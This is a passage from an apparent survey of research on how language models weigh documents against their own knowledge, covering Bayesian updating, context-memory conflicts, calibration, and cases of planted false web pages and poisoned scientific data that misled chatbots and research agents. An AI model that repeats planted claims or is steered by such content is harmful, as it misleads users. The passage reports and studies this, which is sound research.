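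Ashkinaze and colleagues measured source discernment as the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much the answer changed. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. When they compared two sites that had made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. The size of the change correlated slightly more with popularity than with reliability (0.07 against 0.03 overall), though both correlations are tiny.

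The models differed far more on the other two axioms. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to move more for worse claims, to 0.22 for GPT-5, the newest model tested (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53% of its correct answers and GPT-5 kept 92%. Larger and newer models generally did better on these two measures but no better on source discernment. Across all trials, models with a wrong first answer moved away from the truth in 22% of trials and towards it in 21%.

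The axioms only approximate Bayes' rule. A model can't know that its first answer is right, and if it was only 60% confident, it should change its answer when a source with a reliability of 0.95 disagrees. The experiment recorded answers but not confidence, so even a large drop in confidence went undetected if the model kept its answer. The researchers also assigned claims to sites at random, so about one claim in five was true whichever site it came from. A model that knew this would have been right to ignore the site names. Source discernment therefore tests whether models use what they already know about news sites, and on this test they hardly do.

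Part of the reason is that models don't fully use what they know. In one version of the experiment, the prompt told the model to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to move its answer further for more reliable sources. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat 1 as the ceiling for the 0.46 figure and conclude that models often fail to apply their own ratings. The true ceiling is probably lower, since the size of a change also depends on how far the claim was from the first answer, but the models could still do much better.

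Other prompts involved trade-offs. Telling the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved their source discernment, but they changed their answers too much overall and abandoned more correct ones. Asking them to first consider whether their original answer was right helped them keep correct answers.

One might object that "a news site said so" is only hearsay from the user. For two of the smaller models, the researchers therefore also described the claim as one that the model had verified by searching the web, or presented it as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment remained close to zero. This is still simpler than real retrieval, where a page contains an argument and other details as well as a number. (The next section covers *ClashEval* and other tests of which answer wins when models read whole passages.)

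### How much evidence stands behind an answer

Bayes' rule requires a model to keep track of how firmly it holds its current answer. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another 32 times in 64. A sensible estimate for either coin is that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads in only 4 of 16 further tosses, the estimate for the first should fall to 30%, while the estimate for the second should fall only to 45%. (These figures assume that every bias was equally likely at the start, in which case k heads in n tosses give a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2).)

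Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models saw evidence about a coin, sometimes as a full record of tosses and sometimes as a summary with the number of heads and tails. The researchers then added m new tosses and fitted

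new estimate = c + a × (share of heads in the old evidence) + S × (share of heads in the new tosses)

The weight of the old evidence is m × a/S, which for an ideal reasoner equals the number of tosses in that evidence. If 16 new tosses influence a model's estimate as much as the old evidence does, then a equals S and the model gives the old evidence the weight of 16 tosses, even if that evidence contained 64.

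That is roughly what happened. Across the nine models, a record of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 new ones, while a summary of 64 tosses was worth anywhere from 9 to 151. The weight also depended on whether the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, though the two are mathematically equivalent here. Four of the larger models show the spread:

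| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every number in the table should be 64. The largest models were no closer to it on average than the smallest.

Two models that give the same answer, or one model that gives it twice, can therefore respond very differently to the next document. Li and colleagues showed this by picking records and summaries that had led to almost identical estimates, then adding the same 16 tosses. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started with the summary as when it had started with the record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far with the record. This matters for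 chatbots that compress long conversations into notes, since a note may preserve the model's answer but make it much easier or harder to change. No fixed correction would work, because the error goes in both directions.

Layout also affected how far predictions moved. When new tosses continued a 64-toss record on the same line instead of starting a new one, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for the next toss did not respond to them. New evidence given as counts moved estimates about twice as far as the same evidence written out toss by toss.

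The researchers propose that these models keep no running count of their evidence, and instead reconstruct it from the text each time they answer. The effect of reasoning supports this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their answers then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or as a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, although Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

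Coin tosses are far simpler than documents, and everyone can agree on the right answer. If a model without reasoning can't weight evidence consistently over 64 tosses, it seems unlikely to do so across several articles of varying quality, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Prompts that state the reliability

A model might weigh sources badly only because it doesn't know how reliable they are. Li and colleagues tested this by telling six models that a source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and that the source put the probability of heads at some figure. To calculate the ideal response, they assume that the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative, so the model's estimate should start at r times the source's figure plus (1 − r) times 0.5. If the source's figure rises by 10 points, the estimate should rise by 9.5 points for the 95% source and 5.5 points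 for the 55% source.

Later tosses can also show that the source was wrong. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.95 puts the probability of heads at 0.75, and the next 16 tosses include only 4 heads. By the same formula, the probability that the source is right falls from 0.95 to about 0.01, and the estimate should depend almost entirely on the tosses.

When the question was about the next 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the worse source at the start and moved away from that source's figure more readily after new tosses. Even so, its initial estimate rose by 8.2 points for each 10-point rise in the worse source's figure, when it should have risen by 5.5. Gemma 3 27B initially took both sources at face value. Llama 3.1 8B did not distinguish between the sources, and new tosses did not change its estimate. It treated a source's report in the same way as an instruction to assume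 a probability. When the question was about the next toss, however, Llama did revise its estimate after new tosses, giving the source's figure as much weight as 54 tosses.

None of these six models reasoned before answering. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, compared models with and without reasoning, and also calculated how much a small chance that a description is wrong should lower its value. They measure a description's value by the number of examples that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount. In one illustration, a very precise description is worth about 106 examples if it is certainly about the right task. If there is a 10% chance that it is about a different task, it is worth only 4.7, and making it more precise hardly helps, because they score predictions by squared error and the occasional large mistake dominates.

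Other evidence can restore most of that value. Once the predictor has seen 100 examples, the doubtful description is worth a further 83.5, compared with 103 for the certain one, because the predictor can usually tell from the examples whether the description applies. This suggests that a document that might be wrong is much more useful when there is something to check it against.

For their test of language models, Nguyen and colleagues asked for the next number in a series. The prompt listed one, two or four numbers and described the average from which they came, for instance as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. It warned that there was a 10% or 50% chance that the description was wrong, in which case the average was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. The descriptions really were wrong at the stated rate. A Bayesian predictor compares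 the description with the listed numbers and relies on it less if they disagree. The table shows what the description was worth, in examples, to each predictor:

| Predictor | 10% chance of error | 50% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Keeps the stated chance whatever the numbers show | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Ignores the warning | −0.1 | −1.0 or lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.9 |
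| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 0.9 | −0.1 |

With reasoning, two of the three models used the stated reliability almost perfectly. Without it, they got little or nothing from the description.

The result depended on whether the prompt said what to expect if the description was wrong. In another version, the warning gave a 50% chance of error but said only that the average would then be "unknown". Most models with reasoning now gave the description close to half of its usual weight, however well or badly it fitted the numbers. When the researchers restored the missing information, the share of replies close to the Bayesian answer rose from 15% to 98% for Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 90% for GPT-6 Sol. The same information was missing from the bridge example,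 and without it a reader who knows how often a source is wrong still can't work out how far to believe it.

The models also showed this ability in a task in words. They had to give the probability that an office message belonged in folder A, using a few already sorted messages and a policy note with a 50% chance of being wrong. The results cover messages where checking the note against the sorted examples changed the answer. With four examples, 99% of Haiku 5.5's probabilities and 87% of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the Bayesian answer than to one that kept the note's chance of being wrong at 50%. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's share was 45%.

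Informal wording undid much of this. In the number task, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with phrases such as "about 510, give or take 10" and mentioned no chance of error. Haiku 5.5 often repeated the figure in the description and disregarded the listed numbers, even in replies that included reasoning. In the case where the description should have received a weight of 0.20 and the four listed numbers the rest, Haiku gave the description 0.72 when the prompt used "give or take" and 0.93 when it used a plus-or-minus sign. Most documents are worded this informally, and few give an error rate.

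## Which answer wins when a document contradicts what the model knows

Most experiments on misleading documents give no error rate either, and they record the model's answer but not its confidence. In the standard experiment, researchers first ask a question closed-book to find out what the model remembers, then ask it again with a document that supports a different answer. They count how often the model gives the document's answer (the follow rate), keeps its own, or does neither because it declines to answer or says something else.

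A fair test of how often a model follows documents includes correct documents as well as false ones. A model that ignored every document would have a follow rate of zero and a perfect score on a test made up only of false documents, but it would be useless for answering questions from search results.

### Altered passages

*ClashEval* ran this experiment on six models current in 2024, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and the news. Each question came with a page that answers it, which the researchers altered in up to ten ways. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed names and places to three degrees, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

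The table shows what the models did when their closed-book answer was right and the page was wrong. For comparison, the last column shows how often they followed the page when only the page was right.

| Model | Followed the wrong page | Kept its right answer | Neither | Followed the page when only the page was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
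| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

*ClashEval* calls the tendency to follow a wrong page "context bias". It also uses that name for summary scores of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o, about half the rates in the table. Claude Opus followed wrong pages half as often as GPT-4o but followed correct ones just as often, so it was better at telling them apart, not just less likely to follow pages in general.

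Models are usually right to trust the page they are given. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions in *ClashEval* correctly without a page and 94% with the unaltered page. But most of the pages in the test were wrong, and *ClashEval* warns that its rates don't represent everyday use.

Models were less likely to follow the page when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average token probability of the closed-book answer, for the three models whose token probabilities were available. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the follow rate was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. The effect is in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but it is weak. At the same slope, a rise from zero to full confidence would lower the follow rate by only 10 to 45 points.

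Models also followed the page less often as its answer moved further from their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without the page, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, although the correct figure was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched when the page gave 30 or 45 mg. Rejecting 300 mg makes sense, since a surprising claim is evidence against its source. However, plausible errors get past this check, and human readers are also more likely to miss them.

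Adding four related pages reduced how often GPT-4o followed the wrong page from 58% to 38%. The drop was smaller for Claude Opus, from 29% to 24%, and it also followed correct pages less often (78% of the time instead of 90%).

The researchers also tried using confidence to pick the answer. They kept the closed-book answer if it had a higher token probability than the answer given with the page, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But the two kinds of answer had very different probability distributions, so comparing raw probabilities was misleading. When the researchers compared each answer's percentile among answers of its own kind, accuracy rose to 75.4%. However, GPT-4o more often kept a wrong answer when the page was right, and its score for that error rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

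### True documents about the wrong year

A document can mislead a model without containing anything false. If someone asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a search may return a page that correctly gives the wage for 2016. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared the effect of such pages with that of false ones. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and gave each of them three short documents:

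- a correct document, which gives the 2015 wage
- an out-of-scope document, which gives the 2016 wage and says that it is for 2016
- a false document, which gives the 2016 wage as the wage for 2015

The false and out-of-scope documents therefore support the same wrong answer. Other questions depend on a difference in place, or on two people or things with the same name. Every question has five options, including "insufficient information".

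Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book, which left between 388 and 512 per model. The averages were:

| Documents supplied | Right answer | Wrong answer suggested by the misleading document |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% | 29.3% |
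| False alone | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| False and correct | 77.1% | 21.0% |

OLMo 2 13B accounts for much of the 29.3%. Out-of-scope documents misled it 72.8% of the time, compared with 16% to 26% for the other five models.

An answer copied from the false document is faithful to that document but untrue. If the model copies from the out-of-scope document, its answer is neither faithful nor true, because a statement about 2016 doesn't support an answer about 2015. Even someone who wants only calibration relative to the context would count that answer as an error.

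Adding the correct document almost eliminated the errors caused by out-of-scope documents, perhaps because both can be true, as when a wage is one figure in 2015 and another in 2016. When the correct document was paired with a false one that contradicted it, models gave the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct document came first and 38.1% if the false one did. Both documents came after the question, so the first was also the closest to it, and the experiment can't show whether being first or being close made the difference. Either way, a false page at the top of the search results could mislead a model even if a correct one follows.

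A model may use a figure for the wrong year because it doesn't notice the mismatch. When asked separately whether each document applied to the question, the models recognised only 62% of out-of-scope documents as inapplicable. Even when a model had correctly judged the document inapplicable, it still gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so the model may not have made the same judgment while answering.

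Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from applicable documents, not to correct those documents from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if the applicable documents were missing or in conflict. With an out-of-scope document alone, errors fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but right answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. The abstentions followed the instruction, but many replaced answers that the models had got right without it. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models were given only the correct document and should have answered.

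It could do little about false documents. When the only applicable document is false, an instruction to be faithful requires the false answer. The models gave that answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% before. When a correct document contradicted the false one, the instruction required the models to abstain, but they did so only 44.5% of the time.

Some of the closed-book answers were probably lucky guesses. The researchers rearranged the options on 200 of the questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in three different orders. The error rate fell from 27.7% to 17.6% with out-of-scope documents and from 71.1% to 57.9% with false ones. Firmer knowledge reduced errors somewhat, but models given false documents still answered wrongly more than half the time.

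### Why studies disagree about stubbornness

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models answer from memory or follow the text. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with another name of the same type. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of these passages, in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. Models often gave the answer they remembered instead of the one in the passage, in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on another.

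In work first released in 2023, Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write a whole passage supporting the false answer. One such passage calls Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and a government website. Models followed the text about 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). When only one name is swapped, a model can reject the new name using details that still fit the original (the Quant passage also mentions the keeper of the keys to the kingdom), but a passage written to fit the false answer has no such clues.

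Kortukov and colleagues considered both designs unrealistic because people mostly add documents to correct a model. They therefore looked for questions that models had answered wrongly closed-book and supplied real pages containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the page listed cholera. Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. However, they sometimes switched to a different wrong answer. Llama 2 7B did so 21% of the time on average, and switched to the right answer 77% of the time.

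These results don't show that models would give up correct answers as easily as wrong ones. A model is likely to know little about a question it gets wrong, so it may have had only a weak memory that conflicted with the document. Kortukov and colleagues did find that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if it also appeared in the document. Xie and colleagues similarly found that when models were given evidence on both sides, they often preferred the side that agreed with their memory. This may help explain why a correct document was so effective in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where the models already knew the right answer.

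Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how general such findings are with 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the basic version, the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Other questions concerned athletes, authors, companies and languages. Several factors mattered:

- **Writing.** A fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely than a bare sentence did in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.
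- **Size.** Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53. An earlier study of GPT-3 models by Si and colleagues had found the opposite.
- **Familiarity.** In 17 of the 31 models, frequently mentioned countries were clearly harder to override than rarely mentioned ones. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B this effect was absent, perhaps because those models had seen so much text that they knew even the rare countries well.
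- **Post-training.** It made Qwen3 models less likely to give the remembered answer, by 13 points on average, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models more likely to do so, by 21 points.

Some models appeared to favor the document only because they had not learned the correct answers. The smaller ones almost never rejected a false claim about who wrote a book, but they also couldn't name a single author when no claim was present.

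The wording of the question had the largest effect. Replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 points in Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. If so, a follow rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave with another.

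### A model that has already answered

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. When a model only reads one document, how well the document is written matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters more. When the instructions specify which source to use, they matter most of all.

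To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their creators. Each question came after a single false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director. In a second version, the model answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a further test on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge. The table shows how often the models followed the document. It classes facts as well known or obscure by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

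| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

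When the models were given only the sentence, familiarity made almost no difference except in Llama 4 Maverick. It began to matter once the model had already given an answer, and for Claude and GPT-5.5 that answer had to be in an actual earlier turn. Telling GPT-5.5 in the prompt that it had previously given an answer left its follow rate at 98.2%, compared with 84.0% overall when its answer was in an earlier turn.

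The figures overstate the problem, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book, and on the rest they had no right answer to give up. But ignorance can't fully explain the figures, because in the version where the prompt merely reminded models of their earlier answers, Claude gave up 93% of its correct ones and GPT-5.5 gave up 98%. A model may also take a one-sentence claim with no source as a correction by the user or a premise to accept, rather than as evidence about the world.

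The models' behavior under the last instruction supports this reading. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could all ignore the false sentence when instructed to. When instructed to use only the document, every model did so essentially every time.

### Which source the prompt puts first

Longer passages are harder to ignore. Sun and colleagues also told models to answer from their own knowledge, but included a full passage in the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contrary claim, and 33.7% when the contrary claim was plausible. GPT-5.5's 6.1% in the previous table suggests much better control, but the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences and warned of errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from collections in which more than one answer has support, and counted as correct whichever answer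 the model had originally believed. When GPT-5.2 followed a plausible passage, it was therefore disobeying its instructions but not necessarily giving a less accurate answer.

The model also struggled to set aside what it knew when told to answer only from the passage, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's knowledge. Memory therefore affected its answers about the text, just as the text affected its answers from memory. The conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy out the relevant sentence.

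Developers often tell a model to check its documents before answering, to protect it from false information. Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that this instruction can backfire. They collected 3,629 questions about news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each. The Baseline prompt warned that the passage could be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed. The Verify prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. The table gives the share of false passages that each model followed, for events before and after the end of its training data.

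| Model | Before, Baseline | Before, Verify | After, Baseline | After, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

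For events the models could have known about, Verify made all five models follow false passages more often. Most of the additional errors were on questions they had answered correctly under Baseline. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. Both failures could occur on the same question. One question concerned the America First Caucus, which US representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini accepted a false passage that called it the Freedom First Caucus, but declined to answer when given a true passage.

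The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority rather than from the checking. Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check. On 902 recent questions, it produced the highest follow rate in each of the five models tested with it. For o4-mini, the rate was 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% with this prompt, and 95.6% under Verify. The prompts also differ in wording, which may account for some of the difference.

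Another prompt warned that passages might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. For older events, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost under Verify, and accuracy with true passages hardly changed. The warning did much less for recent events, because the models had no knowledge of them to fall back on, and o4-mini still followed 75% of false passages.

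The high follow rates for recent events are less damning for the same reason. If a model has no answer of its own and the passage looks like ordinary news, following the passage is often the best guess, but it would be wrong to give that guess with high confidence. One weakness of the study is that Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check. GPT-5.1 agreed with its judgments on 92% of a sample of 200.

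### Professional documents and newer models

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They started from advanced questions in health, psychology and economics and kept only the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. Another language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The researchers also used two older collections of conflicting documents.

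In most of these tests, the models followed the document more than half the time, even though they knew the answer and could reason first. The exception was FaithEval, a collection whose passages openly contradict common sense and were the easiest to resist. The psychology documents misled the models most. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether models told the user about the conflict. About a third of responses did, and GPT-5.4 did so much more often than the others. Gemini and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. For every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still followed the document.

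A second experiment embedded the documents in realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Plausibility again made a large difference, with the models flagging nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The plausibility ratings came from the models rather than from experts, so the difference partly means that models fail to flag what they find believable.

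These documents were unusually good fakes, and the researchers gave the models no system prompt. Better instructions might help, as they did for GPT-5.1.

### Pages planted to mislead

Models that search the web will often retrieve conflicting pages even if nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for factual questions with a single right answer and asked human annotators to read the top ten results. About 25% of the questions returned pages that supported different answers. However, Liu and colleagues defined conflict broadly, and a single annotator judged each question.

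A false claim planted on a page can mislead a system only if the system finds the page. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) measured how often AI agents that look for and analyse scientific data retrieved planted data, and how often it misled them. The planted data fully misled the agents in about 50% of 450 runs and partly misled them in another 10%. All three systems in the study were vulnerable. Prompts that asked for a more critical approach appeared to help, but largely because the agents retrieved the planted data less often (in 77% of runs instead of 91%). Once they had retrieved it, they seldom recognised it as false. An attack can therefore fail because the search missed the planted data, so a low success rate does not prove that the model can judge evidence.

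Luo and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which models' willingness to accept a false medical claim depended on whether the prompt attributed it to an official guideline or to the speaker. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes Mahmud Omar, who has tested models with invented details in clinical notes and social media posts, on his finding that models make more errors when text reads as if a doctor wrote it. But a formal style doesn't always make a document more persuasive. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to do a task as the false document became more formal, while the other models changed little.

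The best-known field test of 2026 used a joke web page written by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain. In February, his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reported that OpenAI's and Google's products were stating, on the basis of that page, that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. According to Futurism, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results repeated the claim within 24 hours, although they sometimes added that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not treat the claim as true.

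In an earlier and more serious case, researchers invented an eye and skin condition called bixonimania and described it in fake preprints. Smithsonian Magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that described symptoms without naming the condition.

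Neither case is strictly a knowledge conflict. No model had learned who the hot-dog champion of technology journalism was, or that bixonimania did not exist, so the planted claims contradicted nothing the models remembered. In this respect the cases resemble the recent events in Lai and Huang's tests, where models followed most false passages whatever the prompt. A careful reader could still have asked why nobody else had written about the championship or the disease. When a claim would appear in many sources if it were true, the lack of other sources is evidence against it, even for a reader who remembers nothing about the subject.

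That evidence can disappear as other people repeat the claim. Three researchers in India cited the bixonimania preprints as genuine in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted the paper. Before the retraction, a search could have found a journal article that seemed to confirm the preprints but relied entirely on them.

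## What happens to confidence when the documents are wrong or useless

A relevant document can greatly raise a model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be correct. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction rose to 78%, although this training had included no articles. Relevant articles also raised the average prediction across all the questions. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

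This result can't show which kind of calibration was at work, because the article was accurate and the answer it supported was therefore true. Confidence would have risen whether the model was predicting that the text contains an answer or that its own answer will be true. To separate the two, researchers need documents that support false answers. Irrelevant documents provide a different test, because they shouldn't change the model's confidence under either kind of calibration. If its confidence does change, the model is making a mistake in both senses.

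Kadavath and colleagues came closer to separating the two kinds of calibration with school-level mathematics problems. Some of the hints they added were the model's own failed solutions, and others belonged to different problems. The model predicted a lower chance of answering correctly with the failed solutions than with correct hints, but the failed solutions still partly fooled it. Hints from other problems also lowered its predictions. However, a reader can find a mistake in a hint by checking the arithmetic, but can't tell from rereading an article that its date for a bridge is wrong.

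### Three measures that can disagree

Later experiments measured confidence in three main ways: by token probability, by sample agreement (the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer) and by stated confidence. (The predictions in the rodeo example are none of these, because they came from a component that the researchers added and trained.)

Token probability and sample agreement both measure how likely the model is to give an answer when it has the document. If a model reads the article about the Golden Gate Bridge and answers 1957 every time, the agreement is 100%, even if the article comes from a site that is often wrong. Doubt about the article can lower the agreement only by making the model sometimes answer differently. Stated confidence can be low even when the answer never changes. A model could answer 1957 every time, because the user asked about the article, and still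 write that there is only a 5% chance that the bridge opened that year.

Low token probability or low agreement can therefore be a useful warning, but high values are weak evidence of truth when a document is present. Stated confidence may not be more reliable in practice, since a model that could express doubt may not do so.

### Uncertainty falls even when answers get worse

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven measures of uncertainty, the opposite of confidence, on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B using three sets of factual questions. Four measures used token probabilities, and three used the similarity among ten sampled answers.

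The researchers proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when someone adds a document to a question. The table shows them with results for Llama 2 on one collection, PopQA. The last column gives roughly the number of different answers among the ten samples, so 1 means they all agree.

| Answer after adding the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | Measured change |
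|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Supports the answer | Fall | 2.0 to 1.1 |
| Same as before | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 2.1 to 1.3 |
| Different | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall | 4.7 to 1.1 |
| Different | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise | 2.6 to 1.4 |
| Same as before | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 2.3 to 2.2 |

Uncertainty fell whenever the documents came from an ordinary search, even when the model kept a wrong answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The measures based on token probabilities also fell, though some of those changes were not statistically significant. None of the seven measures fully satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to rise, or the axiom about irrelevant documents.

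Adding an irrelevant document reduced average uncertainty over all the PopQA questions from 4.3 to 2.3 in Llama 2 and from 4.2 to 1.1 in Mistral. Mistral's average was then as low as with a document that contained the answer. But Llama 2's uncertainty barely changed on questions where its answer stayed the same (last row of the table), so its overall fall must have come mostly from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer. One possible explanation is that the models often replied that the document did not contain the answer, since this type of measure rates ten identical refusals as just as certain as ten identical answers.

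The axioms are of limited use here because Soudani and colleagues explicitly assume that the document is factually correct and doesn't contradict itself. Under that assumption, a supported answer is true, so calibration relative to the context can't differ from calibration relative to the world.

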